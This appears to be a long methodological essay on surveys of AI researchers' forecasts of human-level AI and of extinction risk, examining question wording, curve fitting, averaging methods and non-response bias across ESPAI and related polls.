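Some surveys offer only broad answer categories. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a poll in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts do not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He had written to the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a group of eminent researchers, and 80 of them replied. He defined superintelligence, following Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

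Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. Russell, one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. They also argued that Bostrom's own survey would have predicted the result. More than half of its respondents had put a 50% chance of human-level machines more than 25 years away, and superintelligence would come later still.

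In 2016, the year of Etzioni's poll, ESPAI's first round gave 2061 as the 50% date for HLMI. The two results don't conflict, because a researcher who held that view would have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. A 50% date of 2061 also allows a sizable chance of earlier arrival. If the chance of arrival is the same each year until HLMI arrives, a 50% chance within 45 years implies about a 32% chance within 25. Someone with that belief would have ticked the same box as someone who expected superintelligence in 2300. Even the 50% date from ESPAI's latest round, 2042, is 26 years after 2016 and falls just inside the "more than 25 years" category.

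The quarter who answered "never" did disagree with the people who expected superintelligence, but the size of the disagreement is hard to judge. At a conference in 2006, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to Müller and Bostrom. In their own survey, where "never" was a box beside a choice of years, only 4.1% ticked it for the 50% date. The two polls also used different definitions and asked different people, but people may choose "never" more readily from a short list of categories than when they are choosing among years.

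### Three versions of the extinction question

ESPAI's three direct questions about catastrophe all use the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the general version, 10% for the one about losing control of AI, and 5% for the one limited to the next 100 years.

The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, and it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The means are also in the wrong order, by about three percentage points. That is about three standard errors at that round's sample sizes, too large to put down to chance. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. Psychologists have found in many other settings that a specific story can seem more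 probable than the broader category that contains it, probably because the story is easier to imagine.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace cautiously concludes that the field's median for the overall risk should be at least 5%, because the median respondent gives at least 5% to every version of the question, and a catastrophe within 100 years is also a catastrophe at some time. That is a reasonable minimum. But a small change in wording can move the median between 5% and 10%, which is the same size as the change on the general version from 2023 to 2024. That trend is still meaningful only because AI Impacts kept the wording of the general version the same.

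Each of these numbers covers both everyone dying and people surviving without power, so none is an estimate of extinction alone. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divide their probability between the two. Some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction, and she suspects that many researchers worry more about those.

Answers to the question about five long-run outcomes also depend on its labels. ESPAI gives human extinction as an example of "extremely bad", whereas Müller and Bostrom wrote "existential catastrophe", which philosophers usually take to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The average answer was 18% in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 14% in the 2022 round of ESPAI, and 9% in the 2023 round. AI Impacts notes that the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* found a median of 2% on a similar question, compared with 5% in ESPAI.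 It would be a mistake to read these figures as a trend over time.

### A catastrophe worth 100 billion dollars

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, set a far lower threshold for harm. In late 2025, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk in three rounds, and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasoning (the Delphi method). They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to design weapons. They judged that measures the researchers considered practical would bring most of the risks below 10%, but none below 5%.

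An event counted as a catastrophe if it caused a million deaths, 100 billion US dollars in losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation to something intangible such as democracy. These outcomes are not equally bad. Dividing 100 billion dollars by a million deaths gives 100,000 dollars per death, about a hundredth of the value US regulators typically place on preventing one. Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than 100 billion dollars in losses. An expert thinking about the financial threshold could therefore reasonably give a high probability to an event far less severe than human extinction.

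Saeri and colleagues themselves warn that the thresholds may not match across kinds of harm, that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to estimate, and that small changes to the scale could push individual risks above or below 10%. The 24 probabilities can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

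Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament put the risk of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Someone could consistently hold that view and also think a $100 billion disaster is more than 10% likely within five years.

### Percentages and odds

The largest framing effect in this literature came from changing how people express a probability. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that members of the public, when asked for a percentage, gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When the researchers asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second, as Bouchard calculates in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

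The researchers changed the format and the examples at the same time. One example was the chance of being killed by lightning, about 1 in 300,000. People who have just read that figure may treat it as typical of unlikely events and choose a smaller number for extinction. A percentage scale may have the opposite effect, because its smallest whole number above zero is 1 in 100. There is little reason to treat either answer as what people really believed, and many may have had no particular number in mind until they were asked.

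Grace doubts that this undermines ESPAI. She argues that a researcher who thought the risk was tiny but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to interpret as "almost impossible". She knows of only one case in which the effect has appeared. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers.

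Her first argument is weaker than it looks, since the public's median in percentages was also 5%, and the odds format still produced a tiny figure. Her point about researchers who have thought hard about the risk is stronger. If percentages only inflated the guesses of people who had never considered the question, researchers who had thought more should give lower numbers, and they don't. This isn't decisive, because people who were already worried may also think about the subject more. The difference between formats is a good reason to distrust the exact level of any single risk estimate, but it gives much less reason to distrust changes within ESPAI, which has always asked for percentages.

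### A share of votes reported as a probability

A report sometimes describes a different question from the one respondents answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on its three-year panel, included a question about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer, and a 28% chance of the slow one.

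Bouchard first objected to the range of options. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and there was no option for less progress. Respondents might have taken that much progress as the minimum and raised their forecasts. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that respondents only had to pick the scenario that matched best, so the slow one also covered anything slower. He agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching", and mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. His reply addresses the logic of the question but not its possible influence on respondents, which only a second version with different scenarios could measure.

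The more serious problem was that the question asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than to give a probability. Suppose an expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the others "moderate". She answers 23%, although she sees practically no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's main choice. Another expert could give the same answer with a very different belief. He thinks that the panel will be unanimous and that there is a 23% chance it will choose "rapid", so he might answer 23%, the average of the possible results, or 0%, the most likely one.

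Murphy defended the design, arguing that nobody can check objectively whether progress was "rapid", but the Institute can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward good forecasts, which gives people a reason to answer carefully. That justifies asking the question this way, but not reporting the answers as probabilities. By 2 December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report and the announcement. The corrected result is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

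Anyone tracking the panel over time needs the corrected version. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel also gave timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario in April and May 2026. A date and a predicted share of votes are different quantities, so comparing them can't show whether opinion moved.

### Asking about extinction at all

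Some critics object to ESPAI's whole approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe, and that some asked respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result on such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do.

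The complaint about assuming HLMI applies to the question about five long-run outcomes. The direct extinction questions, which supply the headline figures, don't include that assumption. The assumption doesn't seem to have raised the answers either. In 2023, the question that assumed HLMI had a mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question. On van Erven's point, the one version that mentions a cause, loss of control, got higher answers than the general version. More detail might make the survey more useful, but there is little reason to expect it to make the results less alarming.

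Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask, though not every survey has to. She also notes in the FAQ that half of the respondents answer questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentions extinction. This is a fair defence of asking the question, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's doubt about how carefully people think before they reply. Respondents who reported having given the subject little or no thought had a median answer of 5%, the same as everyone else. This shows, as Grace argues, that worried specialists are not driving the result, but it would also fit the suspicion that people simply write 5% when they consider something unlikely but can't rule it out.

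An open question doesn't prompt respondents to think about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology, and they criticise ESPAI for treating its respondents as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

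The 3% is compatible with a median of 10% in ESPAI, because one question asks for a person's greatest worry and the other for a probability. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe at some unknown time can still name false information as the greatest worry, being nearly certain that AI is already spreading it. If not naming a risk meant being unconcerned about it, about 89% of researchers would be unconcerned about malicious use, which was the most common answer. ESPAI's respondents ranked their concerns similarly. In 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The 3% also leaves out worries about alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately at 4%, although these overlap with the version of ESPAI's question about losing control.

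ESPAI's higher estimates are harder to reconcile with the open answers. In 2024, 26% of its respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 25% chance, yet the two relevant categories in the open survey add up to no more than 7%. The surveys reached different people, and O'Donovan and colleagues included scientists from other fields who only use AI. People may also worry most about harms that seem close. But some of the high percentages may be loose expressions of unease that have little effect on how respondents think about AI from day to day. That would partly support Dietterich, because someone who had worked through the risk and arrived at 25% would probably name it when asked for their greatest worry.

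## How thousands of answers become one number

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from the answers of 1,714 people in the 2023 ESPAI, and some steps in that calculation require judgment. The risk figures need much less calculation, but they still depend on how an analyst summarizes the answers.

### From three points to a curve

Each respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability, either by naming years or by naming probabilities. People who name probabilities for HLMI do so for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. (Most of the other questions use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

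AI Impacts then drops incomplete answers and impossible ones, in which the chance that HLMI has arrived falls as the years pass. The exclusions that Grace and colleagues list for the timeline questions total about 8% of answers in 2023 and 4% in 2022. AI Impacts treats "never" as a very long wait. In 2023 this was 100 million years, and in 2022 it was the longest wait that any other respondent had given.

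The next step is to fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of smooth curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%. The chance that HLMI arrives within *t* years is

*F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx / (Γ(k) θ^k)*

The numbers *k* and *θ* set the curve's shape and how far it stretches into the future, and the denominator only makes it level off at 100%. AI Impacts picks the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

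Using a gamma curve builds in two assumptions about the far future. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view of someone who sees a 30% chance that machines will never get there. And if the event hasn't happened after a very long time, its chance in any given year settles at a constant level.

Suppose a respondent puts the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) at 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50, the median answers in 2023 among people who gave probabilities. The best-fitting gamma curve reaches 50% after about 150 years. If the yearly chance instead stopped changing after year 50, reaching 50% would take about 200 years, and the respondent's answers give no reason to prefer either estimate.

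A gamma curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses he examined. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors can occur because the method treats a gap of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the scale, even though this one changed the odds from 9 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1.

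Adamczewski refitted the answers with a penalty that accounts for this, and also with more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. He doesn't fully understand why, but it's probably largely because most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts combines the *n* individual curves by taking their average in each year:

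*F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n*

The reported date is the year when the averaged curve, *F̄*, reaches 50%. Sarma and colleagues call 2047 a "median estimate", but a date calculated this way can differ from the one given by the median respondent.

Suppose three people answer in 2023 and put the 50% date at 2035, 2050 and 2200, so the median date is 2050. Averaging their curves also requires the curves' shapes. If each follows the simplest gamma curve (*k* = 1), in which the yearly chance never changes, the three curves reach 79%, 50% and 10% by 2050, an average of 46%. By 2054 they reach 83%, 55% and 11%, an average of about 50%, so the combined date is 2054.

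Now suppose the third person changes their date from 2200 to 2060. The median respondent still says 2050, but the combined date moves from 2054 to 2045. A combined forecast can therefore move nine years earlier when only the most skeptical third of a group becomes less skeptical.

Averaging the 2023 answers gives somewhat earlier dates than taking the median respondent does. The averaged curves give waits of 17 and 34 years for the two answer formats, while Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show medians of 20 and 40 years for the same two groups. Respondents who expect HLMI very soon probably raise the average probability in the early years.

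Averaging the dates themselves would be much worse. In the example, it gives 2095, 45 years after the median respondent's date. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000. About 160 people named a year, so a single answer of 5000 would have raised the mean by roughly 18 years.

In a more extreme case from the raw ESPAI answers, people who named years for FAOL in 2023 gave a median wait of 70 years for a 50% chance, but a mean of 784,000 years. Around 390 people answered in that format, so three answers of "never", entered as 100 million years each, would be enough to produce that mean. When AI Impacts averages curves, an answer of "never" adds a probability of about zero in every year that matters. The different treatment of "never" in 2022 and 2023 should therefore have had little effect on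 the HLMI date, as long as the longest wait given in 2022 was many centuries.

### What the reanalysis changed

AI Impacts announced Adamczewski's reanalysis in Weinstein-Raun (2024), *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The announcement contains no separate analysis, so the two are one piece of evidence. Besides changing the curve fitting, Adamczewski combined the curves by taking the median probability in each year instead of the mean. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, reasoning that the two questions describe nearly the same event.

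| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled 50% date is 26 years later than the HLMI date and 37 years earlier than the FAOL date. Nearly all of this comes from the pooling, because Adamczewski reports that his other changes leave the 50% dates very similar when the two questions stay separate. (His FAOL date of 2110, calculated with AI Impacts' method but his own code, is itself six years earlier than the published 2116.)

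Taking medians matters more at the ends of the forecast. The pooled 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the 80% date for either question under the old method. Pooling alone can't cause this, because if both curves are below 80% in a given year, their average is too. Medians give less influence to the minority who expect full automation extremely late or never, so the combined curve climbs faster once most people think it has probably happened. Adamczewski has very low confidence that medians are an improvement, and chose them mainly because they give the same result whether one combines probabilities or years.

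He argues for pooling because readers will remember only one number anyway and tend to pick the earlier one. He checked 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. His complaint about how people use the survey is fair, but the pooled date of 2073 is hard to use for tracking opinion over time. It combines answers to two questions that disagree for reasons nobody has explained, and nobody has published an equivalent date for 2016 or 2022.

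His histograms of the individual forecasts are more useful here. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, one large group of respondents gives a probability close to 0% and another gives one close to 100%. An average near 50% in those years matches few respondents' forecasts and mostly reflects the relative size of the two groups. The averaged FAOL curve is also very flat. It takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 733 to reach 80%, while the HLMI curve climbs from 20% to 50% in 16 years. A change of a few percentage points can therefore move the 50% date for FAOL by decades, which may be why that date swung so widely between rounds.

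Adamczewski analyzed only the 2023 answers, so he did not retest the 13-year shift in the HLMI date since 2022. There are still good reasons to think the shift would survive a retest. Grace and colleagues tested its significance using people who had named their own 50% year, so their result doesn't depend on how anyone combines curves. Adamczewski's changes also barely move the 2023 survey's 50% date for HLMI. To erase the shift, they would have to move the 2022 survey's date by about 13 years, which seems unlikely when the two surveys are so similar.

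The 2047 and 2073 forecasts both come from answers that researchers gave in October 2023, but the reanalysis is easy to mistake for a change in opinion. A forum post about it was titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, and a plot of results by publication date would show the forecast moving from 2047 in January 2024 to 2073 that December. That same month, other researchers were answering the next ESPAI, which produced a date of 2042.

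### Why the average risk is so much higher than the median

Answers can't go below 0%, so if the median is 10%, an answer can be at most 10 percentage points below it but up to 90 above. A minority of very high answers therefore raises the mean a lot, and very low answers can't offset them. Differences among the low answers also hardly affect the mean. If one of 1,000 respondents says 0.001% instead of 1%, the mean falls by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

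The quartiles that Hanania gives for December 2024 (1%, 10% and 25%) show how much the high answers contribute to the mean. Even if everyone in the lower three quarters had answered at the top of their quarter, they would contribute only 9 points of the 18.3% mean. The most worried quarter must contribute at least the other 9.3 points, so their own average is at least 37%.

Two groups can also have the same median but very different spreads of answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put ESPAI's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' in 2024, but the middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while half of the researchers answered either 1% or less, or 25% or more. According to the study, the models probably echo published polls, so their agreement with the researchers'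 median doesn't independently support it.

### How a median doubles

People rarely have a precise probability of catastrophe in mind, so they write a familiar number such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace tested whether people who dropped out could have distorted the 2023 results by calculating what the medians would be if the missing respondents had all been the least concerned. The new medians were the 45th and 47.5th percentiles of the original answers instead of the 50th, and both were still 5% because so many people had chosen that number.

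When answers are bunched like this, the median stays the same for a long time and then jumps. In the earlier example, it doubled when three people out of 100 switched from 5% to 10%. A much larger change can also leave the median unaffected. If those three had stayed at 5% and the 48 people at 10% had all said 30% instead, the mean would have risen by 9.6 points, but the median would still have been 5%.

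In 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the general version of the extinction question, compared with 51% on the version about losing control of AI and 41% on the version limited to 100 years. Only the second share is above half, so only that version had a median of 10%. The general version was three percentage points short of half, so a small change was enough to raise its median to 10% in 2024.

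Across all three versions, weighted by number of answers, about 46.5% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023. Portfolio reports 51% for 2024. If the mix of versions was similar in both years, the share rose by about 4.5 points, or nearly three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The quartiles also suggest a modest change. The middle half of answers to the general version spanned 19 points in 2023, almost certainly from 1% to 20%, since answers tend to be round numbers. In 2024 it ran from 1% to 25%, so the lower end stayed about the same and the upper end rose somewhat. Together with the two-point rise in the mean, this supports the claim that somewhat more researchers now see a substantial risk, but not the claim that researchers think the risk has doubled.

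The median probability of an extremely good outcome from HLMI fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. We can't tell from the medians alone whether many people changed their answers or only a few, because they don't show what share of respondents answered above or below each round number.

### Comparing like with like

An analyst should compare two survey rounds only after applying the same method to both. For timelines, that means using the same cleaning rules, curve type, averaging method and decision about pooling HLMI with FAOL. For risks, the analyst should compare medians with medians and means with means, and check the share of answers above a fixed threshold such as 10%.

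This will matter more in later rounds, because AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for them, and the code offers several ways to combine the answers. The published HLMI dates for the 2024 round and the one before it differ by five years, but comparing Adamczewski's pooled date of 2073 with the 2024 HLMI date of 2042 would suggest that timelines had shortened by 31 years in fourteen months.

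## Who was asked and who answered

Two surveys with the same questions and calculations can give different results because different people replied. The early polls of AI researchers are especially hard to compare, since their organizers mostly questioned whoever attended a particular conference.

### Polls before 2016

The oldest poll that Müller and Bostrom describe dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a founder of British AI research, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. On his graph, nobody chose 5 years, 1% chose 10, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. These figures add up to only 62%, so either many people gave no answer or the graph shows something other than simple shares.

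Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming. So for at least fifty years, some people working on AI have worried about losing control of it. The poll can't show whether this worry is more common now, because "substantial" doesn't correspond to a particular percentage.

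Two later conference polls show how much the audience matters. In 2006, at an event for the 50th anniversary of the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College, organizers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. "Never" was the answer of 41% of respondents, and another 41% chose more than 50 years. Three years later, Baum and colleagues polled AGI-09, a conference for people who pursue artificial general intelligence directly, and respondents gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. Baum and colleagues assumed that this test captures all of human intelligent behavior, so they meant to ask about something similar. The field is very unlikely to have become so much more optimistic in three years. The results differed because AGI-09 attracted people who already thought the goal was within reach.

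The AGI-09 poll was also tiny, with 21 respondents. They answered on paper without anonymity, and nobody knows how many people declined. Even if they had been a random sample of some larger group, we could be fairly confident only that the group's median lay between their sixth-earliest and sixth-latest answers.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom considered the earlier samples too small and too narrow, so in 2012 and 2013 they surveyed four groups with different backgrounds. The last column of the table gives each group's average probability that the long-run effect of human-level machines would be "extremely bad".

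| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median 50% date | "Extremely bad", mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

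Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the events that the first two groups attended, so those people knew who was writing to them and replied much more often. Participants in the AGI conferences made up a fifth of the people invited but supplied 42% of the replies. They also held unusual views. Nearly half thought that copying a human brain in software would contribute to human-level AI, an option that none of the most-cited authors chose.

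The overall median date, 2040, is the same as the AGI group's median. The other three groups' medians lie between 2048 and 2050. The median of a combined group always falls within the range of the individual groups' medians, so without the AGI group the overall median would have been 2048 at the earliest. Müller and Bostrom summarize their result as "around 2040–2050", and the width of that range mostly reflects the difference between groups.

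This date does not belong at the start of the ESPAI series, because it rests on an easier definition of human-level AI and none of the four groups matches the researchers that AI Impacts surveys. The most-cited authors come closest, but Müller and Bostrom chose them by citations over their whole careers and describe them as senior and older than the average academic. ESPAI covers anyone with a recent paper at certain venues, including junior co-authors. Joining the two would suggest that experts moved their forecasts for human-level AI 11 to 21 years later between 2013 and 2016, but the change in population and definition could easily account for the whole difference.

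The risk answers are even more sensitive to the mix of groups. The average probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 18% across all four groups, but about 7% in the two technical groups, the Greek association and the most-cited authors. ESPAI respondents averaged 14% on a similar question in 2022. Concern therefore appears to have fallen if ESPAI is compared with all four groups, but to have doubled if it is compared with only the technical groups. The technical groups are the better match for ESPAI, but only 55 of their members replied, a minority of those invited.

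### From two venues to six

ESPAI's population is much more clearly defined. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from those two, from the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and from the journal JMLR. AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI than the original two, so their authors might have had different expectations.

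Grace and colleagues found similar opinions at the old and new venues on the questions they checked in 2023, so the 13-year shift in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from 2060 to 2047, should remain if we count only the original two. If authors from the original venues had still forecast 2060 and made up about half of the 2023 sample, those from the new venues would have needed a date in the mid-2030s to bring the combined forecast down to 2047, and that gap would be too large to call their opinions similar.

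The check applies only to 2023. AI Impacts used the same six venues for the 2024 round, so the expansion can't explain the further five-year shift or the rise in the extinction answers. But comparing 2024 directly with 2016 or 2022 assumes that authors from the old and new venues still thought alike.

The response rate has fallen over the series of surveys. According to AI Impacts, it was about 17% in 2022 and somewhat higher in 2016. In 2023, AI Impacts found 20,066 email addresses, 1,607 of which failed, and 15% of the people at the remaining addresses replied. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses, or 10%. If the 19,874 addresses include ones that failed, the comparable rate for 2023 is 14%.

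AI Impacts then removed 472 of the 2,052 respondents (23%) because it had invited them by mistake, leaving 1,580. The organizers find addresses by searching for authors' names, so some invitations presumably reached other people with the same name. Removing these people was clearly right, but it could affect the trend if similar mistakes remain in the 2023 data. If 23% of that sample were also invited by mistake, and their average extinction estimate was five points below that of genuine authors, removing them would have raised the 2023 mean by about 1.2 points, more than half of the 2.1-point rise from 2023 to 2024. There is no evidence that the 2023 data have a problem this large, but applying the same filter to both rounds would show whether they do.

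### Researchers at the leading companies

The 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less, as AI Impacts warns. This probably makes the survey's HLMI date too late. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Executives have commercial reasons to sound confident, and their researchers may be more cautious, but people who see new models before release have some reason to expect faster progress. If these researchers do expect it, their gradual disappearance from the survey population would have made the HLMI date later than it would otherwise have been, and opinion among everyone who builds AI could have shifted more than ESPAI suggests.

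The effect on the risk estimates is harder to guess. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the first two, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, and acknowledges that those who agreed mainly had something to say and included a disproportionate number from safety teams. The interviews show that some people at these companies are very worried, but they can't replace the missing part of the survey.

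### What the missing 90% could think

In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome a chance of at least 10%. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, we can only calculate limits on the share among everyone invited. Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the share among respondents. The lowest possible share assumes that every non-respondent gives less than 10%, and the highest assumes that every one of them gives 10% or more:

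*lowest share = r × p = 0.10 × 0.51 ≈ 5%*

*highest share = r × p + (1 − r) = 0.051 + 0.90 ≈ 95%*

The limits are always 1 − *r* apart, here 90 percentage points, so even a survey with 20,000 respondents would have limits just as wide if its response rate were 10%. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues drew over 4,000 respondents, but its response rate was 4%, so the equivalent limits would be 96 points apart. For the 2023 ESPAI, with a 15% response rate and a share of about 46.5%, the limits are 7% and 92%. This range overlaps almost completely with the one for 2024, so we can't tell from the limits alone whether concern rose or fell.

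Nobody needs to take the extremes seriously, though. The true share could be 5% only if every worried researcher had replied, compared with about one in twenty of the others. A more useful calculation assumes that worried researchers are *k* times as likely to reply. The survey then multiplies the odds of finding a worried person by *k*, and we can reverse this:

*true odds = observed odds ÷ k*

A share of 51% corresponds to odds of 1.04 to 1. If worried people are one and a half times as likely to reply as unworried people, the true share is 41%. If they are twice as likely, it is 34%, and if they are three times as likely, it is 26%. If unworried people are instead one and a half times as likely to reply, the true share is 61%.

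After Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in an online forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, readers disagreed about which of these cases was realistic. One argued that a 15% response rate made the risk figures nearly useless, because unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. The same reader noted that some leading medical journals expect a response rate of at least 60% from the surveys they publish. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a threefold difference seemed implausibly large and that even a twofold one would surprise him. The largest differences the organizers had measured between groups, such as academic and industry researchers, were about 1.5-fold. He thought a reported share of 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

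Christiano's range seems reasonable for estimating the level of concern, although he based it on general experience, not direct measurement. He also argued that non-response interferes less with comparisons over time, but a small change in *k* is enough to explain the small change seen in 2024. The observed odds of a respondent being worried rose by about a fifth, from 0.87 in 2023 to 1.04 in 2024. Suppose that 46.5% of all invited researchers were worried in both years, and that worried and unworried people were equally likely to reply in 2023. If 11% of the worried and 9.2% of the others replied in 2024, the overall response rate would be 10% and the reported share 51%, without anybody changing their mind. Such a difference is plausible, given that the response rate fell by roughly a third.

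The same explanation is much less convincing for the 13-year shift in the forecast HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The response rate fell only from about 17% to 15%. For selection alone to produce the shift, people who expected HLMI early would have had to become much more willing to reply within fourteen months, and people who expected it late much less willing.

### Evidence about the people who didn't reply

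AI Impacts tries to prevent people from deciding whether to take its surveys based on the topic. Its 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. People who opened the survey could look at three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so very few can have quit in protest at the questions about catastrophe. But the invitation linked to earlier surveys, and anyone who recognized the organizers could have guessed more about the topic.

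Payment should also help, because people who take part for money need less motivation from a strong opinion. In a 2023 trial, AI Impacts offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another. The paid group replied substantially more often, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone. Paying more may not help, since Grace mentions an earlier attempt with $100 that, if anything, lowered the response rate.

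The organizers' connections to AI safety may also attract sympathetic researchers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, every combination drew responses from 8% to 9% of recipients. She cautions that this wasn't a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

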